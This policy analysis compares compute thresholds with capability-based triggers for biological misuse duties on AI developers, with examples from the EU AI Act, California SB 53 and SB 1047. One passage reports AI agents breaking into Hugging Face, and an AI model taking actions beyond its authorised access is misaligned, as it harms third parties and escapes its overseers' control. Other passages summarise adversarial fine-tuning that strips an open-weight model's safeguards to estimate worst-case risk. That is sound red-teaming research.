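# Capability-based triggers for biological misuse duties on AI developers, compared with compute thresholds

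## What triggers biological misuse duties, and the choice between compute and capability

Biological misuse duties are legal obligations meant to stop an AI model from helping someone make or use a biological weapon. A developer under such duties may have to test a model before release, report the results to an authority, build in safeguards, and protect the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which a thief could use to run it) from theft. Laws on advanced AI impose these duties on only some developers, and the trigger is the provision that determines which ones.

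The trigger determines which companies have duties under the law. A badly drawn trigger can undermine a law whose duties are sensible, because it can exempt a company with a dangerous model or impose the full set of duties on a company whose model turns out to be harmless.

Most fields of regulation use similar triggers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that puts heavier obligations on whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. Its examples include a US labour law that exempts businesses with under $500,000 in yearly revenue from some record-keeping, and a limit of 100 parts per million of lead in the accessible parts of children's products. A capability-based trigger, which attaches duties to a model because of what tests or experts show it can do, is more like the lead limit, because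 that limit is applied by testing the product in a laboratory rather than by measuring the company's revenue.

AI law has mostly set thresholds by what goes into a model rather than by what the model can do. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the threshold rules of the EU, the US federal government and the UK, and finds that all of them are based on the computation used in training.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

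Training a model means repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its parameters. Each step consists of simple arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP performed during training, not the speed at which they are performed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in a week would take more than half a million of them.

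Nobody has to count operations one by one. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives a common approximation for large language models of the standard design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut training text. The six is there because each token costs roughly two operations per parameter on the way forward through the model and four more on the way back, when training works out the adjustments. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens:

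6 × (3.8×10^9) × (3.3×10^12) ≈ 7.5×10^22 FLOP

Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its estimated compute is higher, at 1.3×10^23. For models that don't suit the formula, a developer can multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

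Drafters have to choose which compute counts toward the total, and people disagree about it. The Commission counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a narrower purpose) and the generation of private synthetic data. It excludes testing. When a developer trains a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs, which is called distillation, it also excludes the compute that trained the stronger model. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They note that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and that many companies may fine-tune the same model, so constantly re-measuring would take a lot of work for little gain.

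Compute thresholds appeal to legislators because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, at almost no cost, and a company that rents out the chips can check the estimate. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, though compute is a rough proxy for capability and becomes less accurate as training methods improve.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Models it applies to | Status |
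|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose models | In force; duties apply since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP | Any model | Revoked in 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^23 FLOP | Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Revoked in 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, fine-tuning included | Foundation models (broad data, general output) | Enacted September 2025 |

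These thresholds have different legal effects. The order's two figures were stopgaps until the Department of Commerce wrote something better. While they were in force, developers above the relevant figure had to report and those below it did not. In the EU, crossing 10^25 only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. A developer can try to rebut that presumption, and a model below the threshold can still qualify on other grounds. The Commission also uses 10^23, separately from the biological threshold of the same size, as a rough sign that a model which generates language, or makes images or video from text, is "general-purpose".

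### Four forms of capability-based trigger

"Capability-based" covers several quite different pieces of drafting.

One form of capability trigger is equivalence to a reference model. In May 2024 the California Senate passed a version of SB 1047, a bill the governor later vetoed, that covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, another paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains the second condition as an attempt at future-proofing, since better algorithms would let developers reach the same ability with less compute. The EU AI Act also has an equivalence standard, "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", but its reference moves as models improve. This difference matters more for biology than for most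 subjects, because a model can drop below the European reference while remaining just as useful to an attacker. Under the Californian wording, a model that performs as well as a 10^26 model of 2024 would stay covered however far later models advance.

A drafter can instead name the hazardous capability. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its first example was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block such uses. The definition was not purely about capability, since it also required broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters. Its capability wording addresses the hazard directly, but someone must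 decide what "substantially" means. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that nobody can decide this with the certainty of a FLOP count.

Under the third form, duties apply when a model reaches a stated result on a stated test. The best-developed precedents are voluntary. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the safety policies of six member companies as of May 2025. It finds them close to agreement on one core question, whether a model significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. This added help is called uplift. Anthropic assumed attackers with funding and up to a year to spend, and compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023. OpenAI's baseline was the tools available in 2021.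 The answer can depend on the baseline and on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do. The Forum concedes that "significant" has no agreed meaning and that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed the line. Companies can accept that uncertainty in policies they interpret themselves, but a statute with penalties needs a more definite standard.

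The last trigger is designation, in which an authority decides that a particular model falls under the rule. The European Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. Designation can cover a model that the rule's drafters did not foresee, but there is considerable doubt about whether a model is covered until the authority issues its decision.

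A law can combine these forms, as the EU Act does with an equivalence standard, a compute presumption and a power to designate. A drafter who combines tests should choose carefully between "and" and "or", because the choice affects which models the law covers. SB 1047 originally covered models that met a compute threshold or had equivalent performance, which widened its reach. The final version narrowed it by requiring both the compute threshold and a training cost above $100 million.

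### Revenue and spending

That $100 million figure is a different kind of trigger, based on money. Such triggers measure either spending on training or company revenue. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York has switched to the same test for its own "large" developers.

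Money tests are good at sparing developers that cannot afford compliance, but a developer's finances don't indicate what its models can do in biology. Bommasani and colleagues also caution against ordinary company-level tests such as head count, because small organisations can build influential and risky models (their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek), while a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. They generally advise matching the threshold to the purpose of the law, and suggest that thresholds based on evaluation results may be appropriate for a law against misuse of particular capabilities.

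### Language models and biological AI models

Two kinds of model raise biological concerns, and a trigger written for one can easily miss the other.

General language models answer questions in ordinary words. The main fear is that they could tutor someone without training, supplying specialist knowledge and helping when something goes wrong. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that information may not be enough on its own, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and materials.

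Biological AI models learn mainly from data such as DNA or protein sequences. They predict, simulate or design biological molecules. A famous example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the concern that people could misuse these models to design new pathogens or toxins, or to get past the screening meant to catch dangerous sequences. Anyone who misused them would likely already know a lot of biology.

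Language models and models that output biological sequences therefore need different tests. For a language model, testers can give novices a task, let half of them use the model, and compare the two groups. That experiment makes little sense for a model that outputs sequences and cannot hold a conversation. For these models, it is more useful to test what trained scientists could do with the predictions that they could not do with existing tools.

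Legal definitions can exclude biological models regardless of training compute. The Commission places models built only for a narrow task, such as modelling weather or physical systems, outside the general-purpose category even at 10^24 FLOP, and a specialised genome model seems similar. SB 53 applies only to foundation models, which must be trained on a broad data set and designed for general output. Executive Order 14110 was unusual in setting a separate compute threshold for biological sequence models, a thousand times lower than its general one.

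### Three invented developers

Three developers, all invented, show how the triggers sort real kinds of company.

The large laboratory trains a general model with 3×10^26 FLOP and has annual revenue of $5 billion. It exceeds every general compute threshold in the table and the $500 million revenue threshold.

The fine-tuning startup has 20 staff and a yearly budget of $5 million. It adapts another company's open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change, to help laboratory workers. Training the original took 8×10^24 FLOP, about what the formula gives for 70 billion parameters and 19 trillion tokens. The startup adds 10^23 FLOP, bringing the total to 8.1×10^24, which is still below the European threshold and about a twelfth of the Californian one. EU guidance also has a presumption for companies that modify other people's models. Technology's Legal Edge, a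 law blog, puts the threshold for that presumption at one third of the original training compute, and the startup has used one eightieth.

The genome-model company has 12 staff and a yearly budget of $3 million. It trains a biological AI model with 2×10^22 FLOP, a fifth of the revoked order's threshold for biological models. Even that rule, the only one written for such models, would not have covered this one.

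The startup's product might give a novice no more help than a textbook, and the genome model might be useful only for crop research. But a compute threshold exempts both small companies without anyone checking whether this is true.

### The dispute

People who want small but capable models covered argue that if a model can give serious help towards a biological weapon, its training cost is irrelevant. The California legislature partly accepts this. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation. Another finding favours not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the legislature has given that priority for now. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill's sponsors responded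 to opposition by removing foundation models below the compute threshold from its scope and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

The opposing worry is that a capability trigger would create expense and legal uncertainty. A serious biological evaluation could take a large share of a $3 million budget, and the company might have to pay for it only to learn that it has no duties. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, calls over-inclusion a compliance tax, although she favours a regularly updated capability-based definition. A developer knows its compute before training but learns its model's capabilities only afterwards, once it has spent the money. If the law is also vaguely worded, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* predicts that some firms will do more than it requires out of caution, while others will mistakenly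 do too little and be punished.

Heim and Koessler propose a compromise in which compute serves as an inexpensive first filter and capability tests then determine the duties of the developers who remain. This is reasonable for the large laboratory, but the startup and the genome-model company fall below the compute threshold, so the capability tests never apply to them.

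## Finding what a compute threshold misses and what it catches needlessly

Exempting companies like the fine-tuning startup and the genome-model company is a problem only if models of their size can do something dangerous. A drafter therefore needs to know how capable models below the threshold already are and how fast they are improving.

California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP seems to miss a lot. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than that to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, adds that these include models that pushed the frontier of AI capability, and that some used far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning, which California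 also counts. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10^26, since McCandlish only said "most".

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply, and McCandlish blames the law's reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold alone. This was a hack, but the law would cover a model that helped with a biological attack only if it met the same threshold.

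### How capability gets below the threshold

Better algorithms are the most general way for a capable model to stay below a compute threshold. A developer who cleans the training data, improves the architecture or finds a better way to adjust the parameters gets the same performance from fewer operations. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from a company that builds language models, gives removing duplicate text from training data as an example.

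*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates, from models published between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. At that pace, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today (the Californian threshold) will take 3.5×10^25 in a year and 10^25 (the European threshold) in about 27 months.

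*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found a newer and much larger number: the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question for a model to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. Less than 18 months later, another model reached that score for 0.04 cents a question.

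It is tempting to apply this to a model that costs $100 million to train. After t years the price would be:

cost = $100 million ÷ 13^t

Roodman and Bye measured the cost of running models, and training costs may not fall at the same speed. Some of the drop also has little to do with technology. They suggest that companies charge a premium when a level of performance is new, and that competition then removes it. They find that the cost falls 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these causes and attributes only about a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues found a similar rate for training, a halving every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year.

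| Years from now | Cost if it fell 13-fold a year | Cost if it fell 2.8-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.7 million | $35 million |
| 2 | $590,000 | $12.5 million |
| 3 | $46,000 | $4.4 million |

The right-hand column is the safer guide to training, and it leaves out any fall in the price of chips. Even by that column, matching a $100 million model would fit within the fine-tuning startup's yearly budget of $5 million in just under three years. So a dollar threshold, like a FLOP threshold, will miss equally capable models as training them gets cheaper. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that covers any company spending at least $100 million in a year and at least $5 million on a single model. On the slower estimate, the cost of reproducing today's $100 million model would fall below both amounts by the end of the decade.

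Distillation and fine-tuning are quicker because the developer starts from somebody else's work. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) combined the two. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 questions, with reasoning supplied by one of Google's Gemini models. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The model's score rose from 27% to 50% on a competition mathematics exam and from 49% to 57% on GPQA Diamond.

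Even at the chips' full rated speed, those 26 minutes of training would have used only about 2.5×10^19 FLOP. Training the original model took around 3.5×10^24 FLOP, so the extra training added less than 0.001%, whereas the EU presumption for modified models starts at one third. A change this small would not trigger any proposed compute threshold.

Those 1,000 examples may have mostly drawn out an ability that the model already had, which would make this less worrying because a careful test of the original model would have found it. The gain in science was also much smaller than the gain in mathematics. Help with an obscure laboratory problem would require knowledge as well as a better style of reasoning, and 1,000 examples probably could not supply much of that knowledge.

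Ansari cites two related techniques from a list by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can reuse components of existing models, or can add parameters to a trained model and continue training it. A rule that counts all the compute behind a model should catch both, but one that counts only the latest training run would not.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that this alone raised its V3 base model's score on the same mathematics exam from about 16% to more than 70%. By DeepSeek's figures, the run used roughly 100,000 chip-hours, about 4% of the 2.8 million used to train the original model.

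Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, confirms that California's 10^26 FLOP threshold includes this later training. But including it doesn't help much when it takes so little compute. By the formula from the previous section, DeepSeek's base model took 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The later training added 4%, which leaves the total at about a thirtieth of California's threshold, although the resulting model is far stronger.

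The overall pace of progress shows some sign of this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its combined capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when the laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length. The timing fits, but several other things changed in those years too. Replacing FLOP with pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would not be enough either. OpenAI has suggested pretraining loss as a basis for voluntary limits, but Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all.

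Finally, a user can run the model with more compute, letting it reason for longer or produce many answers and choose among them. In the s1 experiment, making the model continue when it would have stopped raised its mathematics score from 50% to 57% with no further training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early that the new laws were based on the assumption that larger training runs would drive progress, while companies were moving to this approach. Existing thresholds count only training compute. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measured result, that a task needing a 10^26 FLOP model in one pass might need only a 10^24 FLOP model with enough repeated attempts.

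The 13-fold figure applies directly here because it describes the cost of running models. An attacker who cannot afford a thousand attempts at a problem this year may afford them next year. Making many attempts is a large advantage in mathematics and code, where a computer can check which one is right. The advantage is probably smaller in biology, because checking an attempt often requires an experiment.

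### What open-weight models know about biology

Most of those results concern mathematics. The evidence on biology is more limited, but it shows that training with modest compute can give a model a lot of knowledge of the subject.

WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues published in 2024, is a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. Yi-34B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company 01.AI, answered 75% of the biology questions correctly. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered 82%. With 34 billion parameters and three trillion training tokens, Yi-34B took about 6×10^23 FLOP to train, while outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2×10^25. GPT-4 therefore scored seven percentage points higher with some thirty times the compute. Yi-34B also scored above the human baseline of roughly 60% given in xAI's 2025 model card for Grok 4, although its training compute was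 far below every general threshold.

A multiple-choice score is weak evidence of danger, since choosing the right option is much easier than getting an experiment to work. The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to practice because its questions are about solving problems in laboratory work. Götting and colleagues (2025) found that expert virologists averaged 22% on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. OpenAI has not published o3's training compute or released its weights, but the model is a useful marker of what a leading model could do in the spring of 2025.

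OpenAI itself used o3 as a reference when it prepared to release an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) tested how capable a determined attacker could make the model in biology. They trained it further for that purpose and gave it web access. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level for biology, and was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models.

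Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours. At the chips' full rated 16-bit speed that is 7.5×10^24 FLOP, and the true figure is probably about half that. This puts the model below the European threshold and in the same range as the one the fine-tuning startup adapts. The study is fairly reassuring about the summer of 2025. In it, a developer tested a model that no compute threshold would have obliged it to test, and learned something it could not have learned from the model's FLOP count.

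That reassurance is short-lived, because open-weight models catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. Another Epoch AI analysis, from October 2025, put the average lag for open-weight models of any size at about three months. Both figures come from general benchmarks. If skill in virology spreads at a similar speed, models with o3's ability were running on home computers by about the spring of 2026. This inference could be wrong for particular models if their developers filtered biology out of the training data.

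### Biological AI models and the 10^23 threshold

Drafters of a new rule for biological AI models will probably look first at the 10^23 FLOP threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110. The table compares some well-known models with that threshold. Most of the compute figures come from published counts of parameters and training data, but AlphaFold 2's is an estimate from its hardware and training time.

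| Model | What it works with | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 (40 billion parameters) | DNA | 2.2×10^24 | Yes |
| ESM3 (98 billion parameters) | Proteins | 1.1×10^24 | Yes |
| xTrimoPGLM (100 billion parameters) | Proteins | 6×10^23 | Yes |
| Evo (7 billion parameters) | DNA | 1.3×10^22 | No |
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structures | 3×10^21 | No |
| ESM3-open (1.4 billion parameters) | Proteins | 7×10^20 | No |

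AlphaFold 2 changed structural biology and earned its makers a share of a Nobel prize, but it used only about a thirtieth of the compute that would have made it reportable. The first Evo, which is smaller than the invented genome-model company's model, used an eighth of the reporting threshold. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used fine-tuned versions of Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for a virus that infects only bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. That virus is harmless to people, but designing a working genome is presumably the sort of ability the order was meant to cover.

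The models above the threshold are not obviously the worrying ones either. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data. A much smaller model trained on those genomes might deserve more attention. For biological AI models, the content of the training data is probably a better guide to the hazard than the number of operations used in training, and a drafter can ask about data just as easily.

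The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed the hazard directly. It rated 57 leading tools on how much their capabilities could aid misuse and how easily someone could obtain and use them. It placed 13 in the group most in need of action, and eight of those (61.5%) were fully open.

These are expert ratings, and nobody showed in a laboratory that the 13 tools help an attacker. They are still useful for drafting a rule. More than three quarters of the leading tools fell outside the top group, so a rule covering all capable biological software would mostly burden harmless research. Anyone could download most of the tools in the top group, so duties on later users would come too late. To be effective, duties must apply to the developer before release, and that developer is often a university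 group or a company with a dozen staff.

### What a fixed threshold catches needlessly

A compute threshold also catches more developers needlessly over time. As chips get cheaper and companies spend more, ordinary developers reach an amount of compute that only a handful of laboratories once used.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months while the European threshold has not changed. At that rate, a threshold set level with the frontier would be one-sixteenth of frontier compute after two years. Ansari cites a recommendation from Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10^26 for this reason.

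Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is an example of a model that a compute threshold would catch needlessly if it were used to trigger biological misuse duties. Training it took 3.8×10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold. Before releasing the model in 2024, Meta had pairs of volunteers spend six hours on a planning exercise about biological or chemical attacks, some with the model and the internet and others with the internet alone. The model made no significant difference. However, a small planning study can miss a modest effect, and the EU's threshold also concerns dangers besides biology.

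In October 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating, which set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that leading models use around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed figure, and that large laboratories can absorb fixed compliance costs that would hurt their smaller rivals.

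The word "eventually" matters in that prediction because few startups today spend what a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its rated speed, it performs about 1.4×10^18 FLOP an hour, so the run costs roughly $14 million. If the price of computation fell by a third each year, the same run would cost about $4 million in three years, and many more companies could pay for it.

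Some startups could cross the threshold much sooner, without paying for a large training run. Next year the fine-tuning startup may switch to a newer open-weight model that took 2×10^25 FLOP to train. If the rule adds the original training compute to the startup's own, as California's counting method could be read to do, the startup will have a covered model from the first day, even though it contributed only half a percent of the compute. A drafter can prevent this by specifying whose compute counts, and Sacks's objection is a good reason to do so.

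The claim about 10^27 is harder to accept as it stands. If most of this year's Claude models took less than 10^26, then 10^25 is within a factor of ten of much of the frontier, and a threshold at 10^26 would miss models that Sacks would surely call frontier models. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. IT之家 also describes the recommendation as applying to large AI developers. A condition on company size would answer most of the complaint about startups, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

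Erben and colleagues want to raise one threshold to 10^26 because the largest models now use so much compute, while Anthropic wants to lower another to 10^25 because a strong model can need so little. Both reasons are sensible, but no single threshold can account for both. The two errors may also grow at different rates. Roodman and Bye calculate that the cost of a given AI performance has fallen six times faster than the cost of compute itself. This figure, too, is for running models, but if training behaves at all similarly, the compute needed for dangerous abilities will drop below a fixed threshold sooner than ordinary startups rise above it.

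### Hooker's critique and the defence of compute

Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, while leading Cohere's research laboratory. Cohere's primer summarises her argument in two steps. First, more compute does not reliably make a model more capable, because data, training methods and architecture also matter. Second, greater capability does not reliably increase risk, which also depends on the model's training data, who uses it and what safeguards are in place. The primer argues that thresholds work in medicine and aviation because the quantity measured there has a clear and well-evidenced relationship with the harm.

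Much of the evidence for the first link consists of small models outperforming large ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has over twenty times as many parameters. But parameter counts can overstate the difference in compute, because small models often train on far more text. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion, so training took about 7×10^23 FLOP for Llama and 4×10^24 for Falcon. The smaller model still performs better with about a fifth of the compute, which supports Hooker's point, but the gap in compute is much smaller than the gap in parameters.

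Hooker also warns that developers will game the threshold. A company that expects to land slightly above it has an obvious reason to stop slightly below, and could use the methods described above to recover the lost performance. Cohere has a commercial interest in lighter rules for models of the size it sells, but that does not make Hooker's argument wrong, and events since 2024 have mostly strengthened it.

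Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article written soon after the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, defends compute thresholds. It concedes that compute is a crude proxy for risk but argues that it suits one task, finding the first model with a new dangerous ability. Frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so a new danger should appear first in such models. A regulator can therefore set the threshold just above the models it already understands, require testing for any model above it, and raise the threshold if the tests find nothing.

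The article's strongest arguments are against the alternatives to compute thresholds. A model's number of users and "demonstrated impact" become known only after release, when it may be too late. Testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would require thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk, and the cost could put many startups out of business. Compute is known beforehand, and the companies that use most of it can afford the tests.

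This defence works only if the first dangerous model is above the threshold, which was a fair assumption in 2024. McCandlish's disclosure makes it doubtful for 10^26. Within one laboratory, the largest model is probably still the most capable, so compute may still rank that laboratory's models reasonably well. But laboratories now differ enough in efficiency that a threshold that suits one can miss another's best model. A threshold of 10^25 would be much safer for catching the first dangerous model, but it would strengthen Sacks's objection.

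The article explicitly excludes what happens later, when better algorithms give smaller models the same ability. For biological misuse this is most of the problem, because a given level of ability stays just as useful to an attacker after frontier models have surpassed it.

Suppose the large laboratory's model, trained with 3×10^26 FLOP, is the first that can give a novice serious help towards a biological weapon. The compute threshold works as intended, and the laboratory tests the model, reports the result and adds safeguards. If the compute needed for that ability halves every eight months, another developer can match it with 10^26 FLOP after about 13 months, and California's threshold will not cover the new model. After a little over three years, a developer can match it with too little compute to be covered by the European threshold either. Distillation could shorten both periods. If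 the later model is open-weight, its safeguards may not last, since Ansari finds that fine-tuning removes the protections built into a model.

The warning described in the reply to Hooker would therefore last roughly a year at a threshold of 10^26 operations, and perhaps three years at 10^25. Governments could use a year to improve the screening of DNA orders or to stockpile treatments, and they could learn from the tests what to look for in smaller models. A year is less useful to a legislature. According to Orrick, SB 53 has the California Department of Technology review developments once a year, and a review followed by an amending bill could easily take that long.

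Transformer's article offers an equivalence standard like the one in SB 1047 for models that fall below the threshold, and calls this remedy "a bit of a fudge".

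## Writing a clause that covers models equivalent to those above the threshold

An equivalent-capability clause covers a model below the compute threshold if it performs as well as models above it. Transformer's article called this remedy a fudge. The drafter has to decide which model to compare others with, and whether to update that reference as the technology improves. Someone also has to choose the benchmarks and judge the results. The drafters of California's SB 1047 tried two versions of such a clause in early 2024 and then deleted it, so the bill illustrates what can go wrong.

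### The wording of SB 1047

As introduced by Senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on commonly used benchmarks. Industry practice and standards bodies would determine what counted as similar. The bill also covered a model that scored too low on a specific benchmark to qualify but was "of otherwise similar general capability".

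That last provision would have stopped a developer from avoiding the law by making its model fail one test. It also meant a developer could never prove from benchmark scores alone that its model was exempt. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports a worry that the bill would over time cover smaller models that did strictly worse on any given benchmark.

By April the California Legislature had dropped this provision and the mention of standards bodies. The new clause covered a model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" as a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. It measured performance using "benchmarks commonly used to quantify the general performance of state-of-the-art foundation ...".

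The reference model probably didn't exist, so nobody could have tested it. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the bill's April hearing, includes Wiener's estimate that the largest models so far had used only about 10^25 FLOP. A developer would have had to guess how well a model trained with ten times as much compute would perform. Once such models existed, their performance would also vary, and the clause didn't specify whether to compare with the best or the worst. Under a literal reading, one laboratory could have lowered the standard for everybody by using 10^26 FLOP to train a bad model.

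The March text also included "in 2024" in the plain compute threshold, which could have limited that threshold to models trained in 2024. According to the committee's analysis, the words were left over from earlier drafting, and Wiener agreed to delete them. A date belongs only with the reference model, where it specifies the training methods that the comparison assumes.

The clause referred to expected performance because the bill's duties began before training. A large laboratory can forecast a new model's general performance fairly well from its earlier, smaller models, but a company training its first model has no earlier models to base a forecast on.

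The clause also required the model's compute to be "sufficiently large" to produce the expected performance. If a model is strong mainly because of distillation or unusually good data, its developer could argue that the clause does not cover it, since its compute was not large enough to predict the result. A drafter who wants to cover such models should leave compute out of the equivalence clause.

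The Senate committee asked who would determine which benchmarks were "commonly used", and Wiener promised to make the definition clearer. Because the bill named no authority to decide this, the developer would have decided first and a court might have disagreed later. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

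Naming the benchmarks in the statute would help for a while, but leading models eventually get nearly everything right on a popular benchmark. Regulators then can't use it to distinguish a model that matches the reference model from one that far exceeds it. Companies also withdraw old models, so a regulator might be unable to run a new benchmark on the reference model. An agency that uses a fixed reference model should record that model's scores on many tests or require the developer to keep a working copy.

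### Why California removed the clause

The Senate committee's analysis quotes two objections from a coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce. The first was that nobody could tell what the definition meant in practice and that its thresholds would be obsolete within a year. The second was that the definition equated size with risk, although a smaller or weaker model can be more dangerous than a large, capable one.

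The objection about uncertainty was fair. The objection about size supports rewriting the clause more than deleting it, because a pure compute threshold misses small dangerous models even more often. Still, most of the pressure was for a narrower bill. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) describes AI entrepreneurs stepping up a campaign against the bill, arguing that it could stifle innovation. Wiener insisted that "we're not looking to cover startups", according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

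On June 5, 2024, the California Assembly removed the equivalence clause from the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024). The amended bill covered a model only if it used more than 10^26 FLOP and that much computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

This gave startups much more certainty. A company with a yearly budget of $5 million knows, without running a benchmark or consulting a lawyer, that it hasn't spent $100 million on a training run.

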